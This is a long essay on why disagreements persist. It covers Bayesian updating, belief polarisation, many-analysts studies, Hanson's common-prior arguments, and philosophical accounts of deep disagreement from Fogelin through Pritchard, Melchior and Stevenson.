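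A's likelihood ratio for the report is 4 and B's is 0.5, so A moves from 50% to 80% and B from 50% to 33%. Both applied the odds rule correctly. If they assign the same ratios to a second report and treat it as independent of the first, A goes to 94% and B to 20%. The ratio of their odds stayed constant when they agreed about the evidence, but here it grows eightfold with every report.

A long series of reports may not teach two people what the reports mean. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that this can happen even when both people are almost sure how to read the evidence and almost agree on how to read it.

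In their example, with made-up percentages, one person thinks 70% of reports will be positive if the policy works and 30% if it doesn't, while the other thinks 71% and 29%. Each expects the true figures to be within a quarter of a percentage point of their own estimates, but allows for a tiny chance that the reports have nothing to do with whether the policy works. The first person initially gives the policy a one-third chance of working, and the second gives it two-thirds.

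In an endless series of reports, exactly 70% are positive. The first person becomes practically certain that the policy works. The second never expected 70%, and sampling error can't explain it in an endless series, so this person concludes that the reports are worthless and goes back to a two-thirds probability that the policy works. With those priors, their probabilities will always end up at least a third apart. Before the reports began, each was nearly sure that they would learn the truth and that the other wouldn't.

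Blackwell and Dubins's result holds in this case. Both people now expect 70% of future reports to be positive, so their forecasts have merged, but they disagree about what the reports show.

The example is artificial, because hardly anyone would throw out a whole body of evidence over one percentage point. Acemoglu and colleagues also found that the result depends on how people treat surprises. Agreement breaks down when people's beliefs about the possible percentages have thick tails, which fall off slowly, and survives when the tails fall off as fast as those of a bell curve. Even when agreement breaks down, the two people can stay close together for a long time before they drift apart. The useful lesson for real disputes, where evidence is limited, is that enough surprising evidence makes people doubt its source. A university president might be impressed by a candidate with five papers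 in a journal that supposedly publishes only exceptional work, but would start to doubt the journal's reputation if the candidate had 2,000 papers there.

### When moving apart is rational

*Belief polarisation* occurs when two people with opposite views see the same evidence and both become more confident. It can be rational, though many have treated it as plainly irrational. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) sets out when it is rational and when it isn't.

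Two people may agree about how the underlying facts, the question in dispute and the evidence are related, and have different priors only about the underlying facts. If those facts affect the evidence only through the question in dispute, the evidence must move both people's beliefs in the same direction. Their beliefs can move apart if another factor affects the evidence independently of that question. For example, two spectators look at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player. The other thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is.

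Jern and colleagues applied this to the best-known polarisation experiment. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that it deterred crime and the other that it did not. Afterwards both sides reported being more convinced of their original views.

Their model also includes beliefs about what experts think. A supporter of the death penalty believes there is an 80% chance that it deters crime, but only a 20% chance that most experts think so. For an opponent, the chances are 20% and 80%. Both assume that a study will find the truth 90% of the time if the experts are right, but only half the time if they are wrong, because of their bias. Two studies are then 18% likely to contradict each other if the experts are right and 50% likely if they are wrong. So a contradictory pair makes both readers think it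 more likely that the experts are wrong. Since each believes the experts are on the other side, the supporter rises from 80% to 88% and the opponent falls from 20% to 12%.

Nobody knows whether the people in the 1979 experiment reasoned like this, and Jern and colleagues don't claim that they did. To see whether such cases were rare, they simulated 20,000 random pairs of people for each version of three suitable set-ups. In between 5% and 12% of the pairs, the two people's beliefs moved apart.

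They then tested 417 people online with a problem about a patient who had one of four diseases, two in each of two classes. The participants saw how common each disease was, judged which class was more likely, and then saw two test results that contradicted each other. In one condition, the results mathematically justified more confidence in that judgment, because one result pointed to a rare disease and was probably false. When the experimenters reminded people that both tests couldn't be right, 43% became more confident, compared with 22% in a control group whose test results did cancel out. Without the reminder, the most common response in that condition was still to become less confident. People seem to take such background facts into account, but not reliably.

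Bayesian reasoning limits this kind of polarisation. A Bayesian's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, because otherwise they should change their mind at once. The supporter in the model can go from 80% to 88% after reading two conflicting studies, but beforehand must expect other possible results to lower the estimate by enough to balance this. In *Rational Polarization* (2023), the philosopher Kevin Dorst points out that standard Bayesian assumptions therefore make *predictable* polarisation irrational, whatever background beliefs people have. He rejects those assumptions and argues that predictable polarisation can be rational. Under the standard assumptions, if you can tell in advance that whatever you read next about gun control will leave you surer of your view, you are doing something wrong.

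### What happens when people see the same information

In these calculations, people who interpret evidence the same way should shift their views in the same direction but still disagree, while people who interpret it differently may move in opposite directions. Experiments on ordinary political information mostly find the first pattern.

Alexander Coppock's *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) reports randomised experiments that gave some Americans information or arguments about a political issue. Supporters and opponents moved in the direction of what they received by roughly similar amounts, and backlash was rare or absent. In an earlier experiment, Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby (2018) had people read one of five newspaper opinion pieces or none. Readers moved by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the effect lasted at least a month. Democrats, Republicans and independents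 moved by similar amounts. Two groups that started two points apart would therefore both move and still end up about two points apart.

Andrew Guess and Coppock (2020) looked for a backlash in three more experiments, one of them again about the death penalty, and didn't find one. Their results may differ from the 1979 results partly because Lord and colleagues asked people to judge how much their own views had changed. People who have just read a study they dislike may say they have become more convinced of their original view when their views haven't changed. Comparing people randomly assigned to read a study with people who didn't read it avoids that problem.

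People do sometimes move in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence. *Bayes Factor vs. Posterior Predictive Model Assessment* describes work by John Cook and Stephan Lewandowsky in which scientific information strengthened American liberals' belief in climate change and weakened conservatives'. They explained this by differences in trust. Someone who thinks scientists are making things up can see a new finding as another fabrication, much as B saw the agency's report. Coppock's experiments suggest that this level of distrust is uncommon on most issues, but it may be common on the issues where disputes last longest.

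Researchers can also reach different findings from the same data, because they have to decide how to analyze it. Several projects have tested this by giving one dataset to many teams. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees gave more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction and nine did not.

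Nate Breznau and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams the same international survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams ran more than 1,200 statistical models. About 58% of the estimates could not be distinguished from zero, 25% were clearly negative and 17% were clearly positive. About 61% of the teams' conclusions rejected the hypothesis, 26% supported it, and the rest held that the data could not test it. The analytical decisions that Breznau and colleagues could identify explained less than 5% of the variation in the estimates. The researchers' expertise and prior beliefs also explained little.

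George Borjas and Breznau later reanalysed the same experiment in *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration* (2024), focusing on the views about immigration policy that researchers had stated before they began. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it raised support for social programmes, and teams that opposed it tended to find the reverse. The two groups had chosen different models. The two analyses of the experiment differ awkwardly in emphasis, but their findings are compatible, because ideology can shift a team's average result while explaining only a little of the total spread.

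A and B may not treat the same study as the same evidence. The result might have been different if B's side had run it, and A knows that. A reader who suspects that researchers' opinions affect their results can reasonably use a likelihood ratio closer to 1 for studies by people with known opinions. This is harmless if the reader does it for both sides.

### Outcomes that both sides can check

A and B moved apart after the agency's report because they disagreed about how often the agency reports success when a policy has failed. They can check this against the agency's record. Suppose they look at 100 older policies whose results neither now disputes, 50 that worked and 50 that failed. If the agency reported success for 40 of the policies that worked and 10 of those that failed, the rates match A's figures of 0.8 and 0.2, so B should move from 33% to 80%. If it reported success for 15 and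 30, A should come down to 33%.

They could also turn to evidence from outside the agency, such as hospital records that both trust. If the records show a fall in injuries that is nine times as likely if the policy worked as if it didn't, A's confidence that it worked rises from 80% to 97%, and B's rises from 33% to 82%. The gap shrinks from 47 percentage points to 15. Their different opinions of the agency still separate them, but the difference matters less with each new piece of evidence that they interpret the same way, provided that the evidence keeps favoring the same conclusion.

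*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) builds a version of Aaronson's result on this kind of checking. Instead of a common prior, it requires *calibration*, which means that when someone repeatedly says 30%, the event happens about 30% of the time. Two people who meet suitable calibration conditions can reach approximate agreement by exchanging estimates, however they formed them.

Calibration requires many predictions with known results. Weather forecasters have these, but people who make long-range political claims don't. The two sides of a dispute also need to agree on what counts as a check, and in some long disputes they don't.

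### Whether a prior needs a defence

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006) that if A and B can't settle their dispute with evidence, it isn't enough for either of them to say that people simply start from different places.

Hanson argues that people have beliefs about where their priors came from, and that these beliefs matter. Two siblings might have the same information and differ only in that one inherited a gene that makes people optimistic. Both know that this happened by chance. The optimist can't reasonably think the gene is more likely to turn up in people whose future will go well, so neither sibling can learn anything about the world from the optimism. Hanson formalised this with a *pre-prior*, a person's beliefs about how they and others came to have their priors. He proved that if someone's prior and pre-prior are consistent, they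 must believe that their prior would have been different only in situations where the relevant chances were different too. Two people who agree enough about the origins of their priors must then have the same prior. If they still differ, they should be able to say why one origin was a better guide to the truth than the other.

Most generators have trouble meeting this standard. Aaronson describes an argument by Tyler Cowen and Hanson that traces disagreements back to earlier influences. If two people differ because of their careers, friends or kindergarten teachers, then they agreed before those influences, and their apparent difference in priors is a difference in experience. Before all such influences, they differed only in their genes, which nobody chooses.

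The argument does not seem to apply to values. The economist Stephen Morris (1995) asked why economists let people have their own tastes but were so reluctant to let them have their own probabilities. Hanson replied in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, on Overcoming Bias, that tastes and probabilities mean different things. Calling an event unlikely does not mean caring less about it, so people are not as free to vary their probabilities as their tastes. The libertarian therefore still has a disagreement to explain, but someone who refuses to live in a society that executes people may not, because that refusal can rest on values.

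Cowen and Hanson drew a harsher conclusion in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, that the typical disagreement is not honest. Econlib quotes their summary of the theory, that merely knowing someone's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows. They attributed most disagreement to random influences on belief and to priors that tell each person that they reason better than others. They judged this dishonest because people object to such self-favouring priors in others, and their charge covers self-deception as well as lying. Aaronson cites a survey that gives it some support, in which 94% of professors considered themselves better than their average colleague.

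But people are sometimes right to think that they reason better than someone else. A doctor who disagrees with an astrologer about a tumour has good grounds for thinking so. The charge is more persuasive against A and B, who are about equally well informed and have no particular reason to think that their own cases came from a better source. Each could reasonably move some way towards the other without hearing another argument.

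Aaronson rejected the assumption of a common prior. He wrote that a Sunday school teacher is partly giving five-year-olds a prior, and that the children are not using what the teacher says to update a shared prior over all possible religions. He thought that a person's priors are part of what makes them that person, so Alice can work out what she would believe with Bob's prior without coming to believe it. He didn't conclude that every prior is rational, since then "rational" would mean nothing. But his argument explains why Alice keeps her prior better than it justifies her keeping it. Hanson could accept all of it and still ask why she expects her prior to be more accurate than Bob's.

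*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* calls Hanson's paper "not clearly right" but notes that, if right, it strongly supports the common prior. A more basic difficulty is that people have to assess the origins of their beliefs using the judgement those origins gave them.

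## Disputes over the ground rules of argument

A and B could work out how far to trust the agency because both accepted its past record as a fair test. In some disputes the two sides share no such test, because each rejects the other's way of finding things out. Fogelin (2005), in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, argued that reasons and evidence cannot resolve such disputes, since the two sides lack what they would need to argue at all.

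Robert Fogelin's "The Logic of Deep Disagreements" first appeared in 1985 in *Informal Logic*, a journal about how people argue in ordinary language and how to teach them to argue better. Teachers in the field liked to use current controversies as exercises, and Fogelin thought their textbooks sometimes gave the impression that clear thinking could resolve these disputes.

### What people share when they argue

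Fogelin's first example is two people running errands. The first says he is taking a certain road because he wants to pick up the fish last. The second tells him to go to the supermarket last instead, so that the ice cream won't melt. The first objects that the traffic that way is terrible at this time of day, and the second points out that it is Saturday. These remarks work as reasons only because both people know the local roads and Saturday traffic, and prefer fresh fish and frozen ice cream, though neither says so.

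People in an argument also need shared procedures for settling their disagreements. Two baseball fans who disagree about which player hit more triples last year can look it up in a record book. A fan can show that a particular entry is wrong, but if someone asked why anybody should trust record books at all, most fans would dismiss the question.

Fogelin called an exchange "normal" when people share beliefs, preferences and procedures in this way. He argued that even insults depend on this background. Calling someone pig-headed means accusing them of resisting reasons whose force they would recognise if they had less at stake. Calling someone biased means accusing them of suppressing facts that both sides would count as relevant.

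He concluded that the less two people share, the less able they are to argue. This is a stronger claim than that they will never agree. They may still say "that proves it", but the phrase is pointless when they don't share an idea of what counts as proof.

### Abortion and quotas

Fogelin calls a disagreement deep when it arises from a clash of *framework propositions*, the things each side takes for granted in order to argue about anything else. Both people may be unbiased, consistent and precise, yet the dispute continues after they have answered the ordinary criticisms of their arguments and even if they agree on the facts. A dispute can also be bitter or endless without being deep, since one person may be dense or stubborn in a way that an impartial observer could see.

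Abortion was one of Robert Fogelin's two main examples of deep disagreement. Opponents and supporters of abortion rights can agree on when a foetus's heartbeat begins, when brain waves appear and when it could survive outside the womb. They can even agree that human life is sacred. They still disagree about whether the foetus has the moral status of a person. The biology doesn't settle that question, and neither does the principle, because it applies only to persons.

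Fogelin thought that bringing the hidden premise into the open and discussing it directly would not resolve the dispute. For example, one side may say that an immortal soul enters the egg at conception or very soon afterwards. If asked why, they will explain that this belief belongs to a religious tradition, that the tradition comes from revelation, and that faith sustains it. The other side rejects all of these claims too. The premise is backed by "a whole system of mutually supporting propositions", along with models and habits of thought, so when a critic disputes one part, its defenders rely on the others.

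He thought such people could still reason with others on many subjects. Someone might believe that conserving natural resources is impious, because it implies that the Second Coming is not near, and still give excellent advice on short-term leases.

His other example was affirmative action quotas. The case against them is about fairness to individuals. Some people who benefit from a quota have never suffered from prejudice, and some who have suffered get nothing because the programme doesn't cover their group. Some of the people who lose out never gained from past discrimination, while many who did gain lose nothing. A supporter can accept all of this and reply that white people discriminated against black people as a group, so one group has a claim against the other. The two may agree on every historical fact and statistic and still disagree, because the opponent assumes that only individuals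 can have moral claims and the supporter assumes that groups can have them too.

Fogelin held that no rational procedure could resolve a deep disagreement, though he did not think such disagreements were common.

One of his own notes suggests that the disagreement over quotas is less deep than he thought. He wrote that, in his experience, everyone sees some force in appeals to individual rights, while many people see little in appeals to group rights. If that is right, supporters of quotas already accept much of what their opponents take for granted and add a belief in group rights. The two sides then share enough premises to argue about, for example, whether a group's claim could ever justify disadvantaging an individual who did nothing wrong.

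### Hinges, oracles and missionaries

Fogelin took the idea from the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose last notebooks were published after his death as *On Certainty*. Wittgenstein observed that people can question some things only because they don't question others, as a door can turn only if its hinges stay put. His examples of these *hinges* are mostly ordinary: that I have hands, that I have never been to the moon, that the Earth is round, that a table is still there when nobody is looking at it.

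People don't normally have reasons for their hinges. A reason should be more certain than the belief it supports, and most people are as certain that they have hands as they are of anything. They could look at their hands to check, but they are no more certain of their eyesight. Hinges also show more in what people do than in what they say. Someone who realises from reading philosophy that they can't prove they have hands will still go on using them.

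Wittgenstein then imagined people who consult an oracle where others would consult a physicist. Anyone who calls this wrong is judging them by the standards of physics, which they don't accept. He said he would give them reasons, but asked how far those reasons would go. "At the end of reasons comes persuasion", he wrote, giving the example of missionaries converting natives.

Pritchard (2021), in *Wittgensteinian Hinge Epistemology and Deep Disagreement*, traces this worry to the English theologian John Henry Newman. Newman admitted that religious belief has core commitments for which believers have no reasons, but he argued that all belief has such commitments, so religion is no worse off. A believer in the oracle could make the same defence, as could anyone whose starting points are under attack.

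However, Fogelin's step from hinges to politics is questionable. Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic*, pointed out that Wittgenstein was writing about claims it makes no sense to deny, such as that one has two hands. Disputes over abortion and quotas involve claims open to reasonable doubt. People can imagine that groups have no moral claims, discuss the idea and change their minds about it, which nobody does about having two hands. A person may take a claim for granted in most arguments and still be able to question it.

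### Methods that people can defend only in a circle

The philosophers Michael Lynch and Klemens Kappel argue instead that people in a deep disagreement disagree about *epistemic principles*, which are rules about how to form beliefs, such as "trust your eyes" or "expect the future to resemble the past". A principle is fundamental if nobody can show that it is reliable without relying on it. For example, people can't check whether eyesight is reliable without using it, either to look at things or to read instruments.

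Melchior (2024), in *The Methodologically Flawed Discussion about Deep Disagreement*, quotes Lynch's definition of deep disagreement, which has four conditions. The two people share an aim, such as believing what is true. They trust different methods in the same field, and those methods can give incompatible answers. They accept no further principle that would settle the matter. Each can defend their method only by a circular argument.

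The usual example is the age of the Earth. *What is Deep Disagreement?* (Ranalli, 2018) describes two neighbours, Henry and Richard. Henry, a creationist, believes the Earth is no more than 6,000 years old, and Richard, an atheist, believes it is far older. Henry's principle is that a holy book is the most reliable guide to the distant past, and Richard's is that the historical and fossil record is. If Henry defends his book by quoting it, that gives Richard no reason to trust it.

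The American philosopher William Alston thought, uneasily, that a circular argument could still justify its conclusion. Lynch and Silva, in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, argue that he was right to be uneasy, because such arguments are of limited use. Even if a circular argument for a method helps the person who makes it, it gives an opponent who doubts the method no reason to accept it. Kappel (2012), in *The Problem of Deep Disagreement*, describes the result as the lack of a neutral way to settle which methods are best.

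The standard example doesn't fit the definition very well. *Rationally irresolvable disagreement* (Melchior, 2023) reports T. J. Lagewaard's objection that typical cases involve only derived principles. Trust in fossils is derived, because a geologist can support it by explaining why rock layers form in a certain order and showing that separate ways of dating a rock agree. This defence relies on eyesight, memory and generalising from observed cases, which Henry also relies on every day. His trust in scripture is probably derived as well, from what his parents and teachers told him or from beliefs about how God communicates.

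If so, the neighbours share the most basic principles and disagree about something less basic, where they might be able to argue. That doesn't make the argument easy, because Henry may agree that people should generalise from what they observe but deny that this works for the time of creation. They then disagree about how far a shared principle extends. Lagewaard suggests treating the depth of a disagreement as a matter of degree, which suits this case better than a sharp line between fundamental principles and the rest.

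Ranalli also objects that a dispute about which beings have moral status need not be about which method of finding out is reliable. Defenders of the theory could reply that one side trusts moral intuition and the other trusts God's commands, but that would turn every deep moral disagreement into a disagreement about methods. It also seems to misdescribe the dispute over quotas, in which both sides may reason in much the same way but start from different views of who can have a claim.

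Barker (2023), in *Deep Disagreement, Epistemic Norms, and Epistemic Self-trust*, gives a broader account that is closer to everyday disputes. He imagines two colleagues who disagree about whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory. Connie grew up in a closed religious community, later joined online conspiracy groups, and by default prefers explanations in which somebody intended what happened. Tessa grew up among people of many different views and has no such preference, so she goes by what most scientists say. Barker counts their disagreement as deep because each of them competently follows a different norm, or rule of belief. Neither has to be aware of this, because most people couldn't describe the norms they follow, and requiring awareness would exclude nearly every real case.

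Connie's habit looks much like one of Alexander's generators, since her opponent can supply article after article without changing it. Lavorerio is sceptical of the whole approach and groups the theories of hinges, principles and norms together as the "Fundamental Model", which treats every deep disagreement as a basic difference in how people form beliefs.

### Resolving a disagreement without resolving the issue

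In *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking* (2005), Feldman replied directly to the claim that deep disagreements have no rational resolution. He pointed out that two people can stop disagreeing if either comes to agree with the other or if both suspend judgement.

He gave the example of two people who disagree about which team won baseball's 1955 World Series. They find that two equally trustworthy encyclopedias name different winners. Until they learn more, both should suspend judgement, regardless of which book either of them read first or whether one of them has a bet on the answer.

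Feldman thought the same holds for a framework proposition such as "groups have moral standing". A person's total evidence, including arguments and intuitions, supports the claim, counts against it or is neutral. Two people can compare their evidence and respond accordingly. They may be too stubborn to do so, but he thought a disagreement has a rational resolution if the evidence could be presented in a way that would make agreement the rational response, even if the people involved would respond differently.

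Feldman considered several objections to this conclusion. The first is that one person might have evidence they can't share, such as a religious experience. But they can at least report having it, and Feldman thought the report should carry about as much weight with the other person as the evidence itself. Aumann's theorem relies on a similar idea, since it uses another person's estimate in place of whatever they know. The second objection is that the same evidence may reasonably lead people to different conclusions. Then neither can say that the other is wrong to hold the opposite view, and it becomes hard to see what they disagree about. The third is that framework propositions may be beyond rational assessment. In that case, people who see that several frameworks are equally legitimate have no grounds for believing that their own is the correct one, and should suspend judgement about it.

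People lose little by suspending judgement on a question about baseball, but they can lose a great deal by suspending judgement on a framework they have used to reach most of their other beliefs. If Tessa gives up her way of choosing between explanations, she loses her reasons for every belief she reached by it, not just her opinion about Covid-19. Barker thinks that whether she should give it up depends on the circumstances, including whether she has enough experience of people who reason like Connie to see their way of reasoning as a genuine alternative.

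Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, makes a different objection, that Feldman has solved an easier problem than the one Fogelin posed. She thinks Fogelin was asking whether argument about deep questions can be productive, by which she means that it increases the relevant common ground between people. Suppose one person is certain that groups have moral claims, another is certain that they don't, and both agree to drop their certainty before they start to argue. All they now agree on is that groups either have moral claims or don't, which both could have accepted before they met.

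Feldman pointed out that people who suspend judgement have resolved their *disagreement*, because they no longer hold different beliefs, but not the *issue*. He argued that they had still made progress if they learned that their earlier views rested on a principle they couldn't support. This is true, and in some disputes it may be the most that honest people can achieve. But a university that has to decide whether to use a quota can't put off the decision until its governors reach a view. If it goes on admitting students without a quota in the meantime, the quota's opponents get the outcome they wanted.

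Henderson also argues that Fogelin never claimed that deep disagreements were impossible to resolve *in principle*. Fogelin wrote that argument becomes impossible "to the extent" that the context becomes less normal, which is a claim about degrees. On this reading, the less people have in common, the harder it is for them to argue productively, until they can't do it in practice. This is plausible, but it is harder to reconcile with the end of Fogelin's essay, where he says that some disagreements "by their nature, are not subject to rational resolution".

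Even the weaker reading assumes that people need plenty of common ground at the outset. Lugg thought this got things backwards, and that people often reach common ground by arguing. They can show unnoticed strengths in their own position and weaknesses in the other, and may discover faults in their own beliefs as they do so. He agreed with Fogelin that nobody could settle the dispute over group rights at the time, but he thought recent debate had moved the two sides towards a position both could live with. However, people can reach a temporary compromise without agreeing about who has moral claims, and for reasons unrelated to the merits of the arguments. Henderson reports that another critic thought several of Lugg's methods were really persuasion.

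### How much people must already have in common

Pritchard accepts that hinges have no rational support but argues that reason can still help with disagreements over them. Newman and Wittgenstein allow that two people's hinges may have nothing in common, so that each can judge the other only by standards the other rejects. This situation, called *epistemic incommensurability*, leads naturally to *epistemic relativism*, the view that what is rational to believe depends on a person's system of commitments, with no rational way to choose between systems.

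Pritchard answers that every hinge expresses a single commitment that everybody shares, namely that they are not radically and fundamentally mistaken in their beliefs. He calls this the *über hinge commitment*. The particular hinges it produces depend on a person's other beliefs. For example, a Chinese speaker takes it for granted that she is speaking Chinese, and an English speaker takes it for granted that he is speaking English, without their world views clashing.

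The particular hinges can therefore change when the beliefs around them change. Someone who wakes up in hospital after a car crash may reasonably check whether they still have both hands. If space travel becomes routine, people may have to think about whether they have ever been to the moon, as an Englishman might wonder whether his parents once took him through Norwich. Pritchard proposes approaching deep disagreements "side-on". He argues that attacking a hinge directly will fail, but people can use the beliefs they share to change other beliefs around it, and the hinge may then shift. This is slow, and the other person may well change the mind of whoever tries it.

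His reason for expecting enough shared belief comes from the American philosopher Donald Davidson, who developed it in essays of the 1970s and 1980s. A traveller who doesn't know the local language might hear people say the same sentence whenever it starts to rain. She can guess that it means "it's raining" only if she assumes that the speakers have noticed the rain and are telling the truth. If she allowed that they might be wrong about everything, she could interpret any sentence to mean anything. Davidson called the assumption that other people's beliefs are mostly true the *principle of charity*. It follows that people who understand one another well enough to disagree must already agree about a great deal.

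Gariazzo (2024), in *Against Pritchard's refutation of epistemic relativism*, accepts all of this but denies that it is enough. The beliefs people must share to understand each other are mainly about basic logic and events they can both observe. Those beliefs need not include anything that would settle a dispute about abortion, such as a common way to decide what has moral status.

He tests the claim on a case that Pritchard had used, the early seventeenth-century dispute between Galileo and Cardinal Bellarmine about whether the Earth goes round the sun. Galileo relied on his telescope, and Bellarmine on a literal reading of the Bible. In Pritchard's version, which need not be accurate history, Bellarmine was open to strong scientific evidence, but Galileo's telescopes were too crude to provide it. With the evidence astronomers have today, Bellarmine would have changed his mind about the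 Earth, and then about the Bible as a source on astronomy.

For this to work, Gariazzo argues, Bellarmine must treat the Bible as evidence about where heavenly bodies are. He must also share with Galileo some principle for choosing between explanations, such as preferring the one that makes better predictions, and rank it above the Bible if the two conflict. Finally, he must accept the same observations as Galileo, and those observations must favour Galileo under the shared principle. If Bellarmine doesn't rank prediction above scripture, or refuses to trust what people see through telescopes, he and Galileo could still understand each other perfectly, but it is hard to see how either could give the other a reason to change his mind.

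Pritchard could reply that a Bellarmine like that isn't rational, so the disagreement isn't deep. In 2011 he required the parties to a deep disagreement to be "truth-seekers", who respond to evidence much as the scientific community does. Gariazzo objects that this assumes what relativists deny. In papers from 2023 and 2025, Pritchard requires only that the parties be broadly rational, which excludes incoherence and dogmatism but doesn't guarantee that they share a method. He now also thinks that deep disagreements always concern, directly or indirectly, a question of value that matters greatly to the parties.

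Gariazzo has the stronger argument in this exchange. Davidson's argument rules out two people who share no beliefs. It allows for the relevant case, in which two people share thousands of beliefs but lack the one they need to settle their dispute. Pritchard still has a useful point about method, because Galileo's best chance was to improve the telescope rather than argue about the authority of scripture. His moon and hospital examples are less helpful because they describe a change in a person's circumstances, not a disagreement.

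### Irresolvable by the standards people hold now

Philosophers had argued for nearly forty years about what makes a disagreement deep when Melchior proposed defining *rationally irresolvable disagreement* directly. He thought this would avoid obscure terms such as "hinge" and "form of life".

He takes a dispute between a creationist and a scientist about the age of the Earth and changes one detail at a time. In one version, the creationist accepts a single geological method that can override the Bible, and they apply it and get an age of several billion years. In another, the scientist accepts a single biblical passage that can override scientific evidence, and they consult it and get an age of 6,000 years. In the last version, both believe whatever they hear from a religious leader who is also a trained geologist.

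Any one of these small changes ends the dispute, even if the creationist keeps the rest of the religion and the scientist keeps the rest of the science. Melchior expects readers to feel that none of the altered disputes was ever deep. Each change gives the two sides a double crux, whereas before they had no method they both accepted for answering one.

His definition generalises this. A disagreement is rationally irresolvable when the two people have no available method that both believe is a proper way to find the answer. He assumes that both are honest and *subjectively* rational, meaning that they follow their own standards of what is reasonable. He distinguishes this from *objective* rationality, which means following the evidence where it really leads. If two people both trust a crystal ball and accept its answer, they have rationally resolved their disagreement only in the subjective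 sense.

He had a good reason for choosing the subjective sense. If no sound method exists for answering a question, two perfectly rational people would notice this and suspend judgement, so they would agree, as Feldman said. If a sound method exists and one of them believes in it but ignores its result, that person is only being stubborn. The interesting case that remains is disagreement about which methods are sound.

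This makes irresolvability relative to the standards that the two people hold at the time. Melchior says so explicitly, using the example of two people from different cultures. If one moved to the other's country, that person might gradually absorb its standards through education, and the disagreement would end. He still counts the disagreement as irresolvable because he holds fixed what each person now believes about rationality.

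Some of the apparent disagreement between optimists and pessimists comes from their answering different questions. Feldman can say that the dispute about the Earth has a rational resolution, because the evidence shows that the Earth is billions of years old and the creationist ought to accept it. Melchior can agree, and add that the creationist will not accept it while he follows his current standards. Pritchard is asking how those standards might change over time. Calling the dispute "irresolvable in principle" is therefore too strong if it means that no reasonable steps could ever bring the two sides together, but defensible if it means that no argument will do so while their standards stay the same.

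It is unclear from the definition how many real disputes are like this. To be sure that one is, somebody would have to establish that the two people share no relevant method and no way of testing the methods they disagree about, which is hard to do. A creationist who relies on geologists to find oil already trusts some geological reasoning, and may be closer to the first of Melchior's altered versions than either neighbour realises. He can answer that geology works for oil and fails for the age of the Earth, but he then has to say why, and the scientist can question his explanation.

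In 2024 Melchior recommended dropping the term "deep disagreement". He thought philosophers were wrong to test their theories of it against intuition, as they might with "knowledge", because Fogelin had introduced it as a technical term. He also noticed that they switch between two meanings, a disagreement that is hard to resolve and a disagreement about a deep question. The two often go together, but people can also be hopelessly stuck over something trivial.

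### Hinges and accumulated cases

Alexander's libertarian is hard to persuade for a different reason from the creationist. The libertarian accepts from the start that a successful regulation counts in favour of regulation, so more such cases can reduce the libertarian's distrust, however slowly.

A hinge supposedly works differently, because it determines what counts as a case. In terms of the odds rule, the libertarian has a low prior, and the creationist may have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. Suppose the creationist starts out thinking there is a one-in-a-million chance that the Earth is old. If he thought each independent piece of geological evidence was four times as likely on an old Earth as on a young one, ten pieces would raise that chance to about 50%. If he thought each was only 1% more likely, he would need about 1,390. But if he believes God could just as well have made a young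 Earth that looked old, every piece is equally likely either way, and no amount of such evidence will change his mind.

The contrast is less sharp in practice. Few people hold a ratio of exactly 1, and someone who doubts all geological evidence may do so because they have heard of scientists who were wrong or dishonest. Further experience could weaken that doubt. Conversely, a presumption learned from past cases can start to shape how a person interprets new ones. Connie may have learned from real conspiracies to suspect that events are intended. If she now explains each apparent accident as a plot, accidents can no longer weaken her suspicion.

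One person can also have both a factual objection and an objection of principle. An opponent of quotas may believe that they usually help people who would have succeeded anyway, and that only individuals can have moral claims. Good studies of who benefits could overturn the first belief, and the opponent might then object less strongly. But they would still think it unfair to penalize an innocent person for what other members of the same group did, and those studies are irrelevant to that objection.

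## Agreement on the facts, disagreement about what matters

In *Ethics and Language* (1944), the American philosopher Charles Stevenson gave the standard account of disputes, like the one over quotas, that can outlast agreement on the facts. He distinguished disagreement in belief, where two people believe things that cannot both be true, from disagreement in attitude, where they want things that cannot both happen.

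### Belief and attitude

If one spouse thinks their anniversary is in June and the other thinks it is in July, they disagree in belief, and the marriage certificate will settle it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* quotes Stevenson's examples of disagreement in attitude. Mrs A wants to invite the social elite to a party, while Mr A wants to invite his old friends. John's mother doesn't want him to play football because it is dangerous. John agrees that it is dangerous but wants to play anyway.

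Most disputes combine disagreement in belief with disagreement in attitude. When a union and a company argue about pay, they may disagree about how far the cost of living has risen and whether the company can pay more and still make a profit. If they agreed on every figure but the union still wanted a rise that the company refused, the dispute would continue. If they settled on a rise, the dispute would end, even if they still disagreed about the cost of living. Stevenson concluded that disagreement in attitude is what makes a dispute an ethical one.

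Facts often change attitudes. John's mother, who doesn't want him to play football, might relent if she learned that it was safer than she thought. But Stevenson saw this as cause and effect, and the effect depends on what the listener already cares about. Telling John about the risks again won't change his mind, because he knows them and wants to play more than he wants to avoid them. Stevenson therefore concluded that reasoning may be unable to settle some ethical disputes. Yale denied him tenure, apparently because of this conclusion, which was unwelcome after the atrocities of the Second World War.

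Stevenson counted any factual statement as a reason if a speaker thinks it likely to alter attitudes. This definition is a weak point because it doesn't separate considerations that ought to move someone from those that merely do, and people who think values are open to argument care most about that difference. He also held that moral judgements mainly express attitudes, but his distinction between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude is useful without that theory. Someone who believes there is a true answer about whether John should play can still accept that the injury statistics don't supply it.

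### Five hundred murders and fifty gun owners

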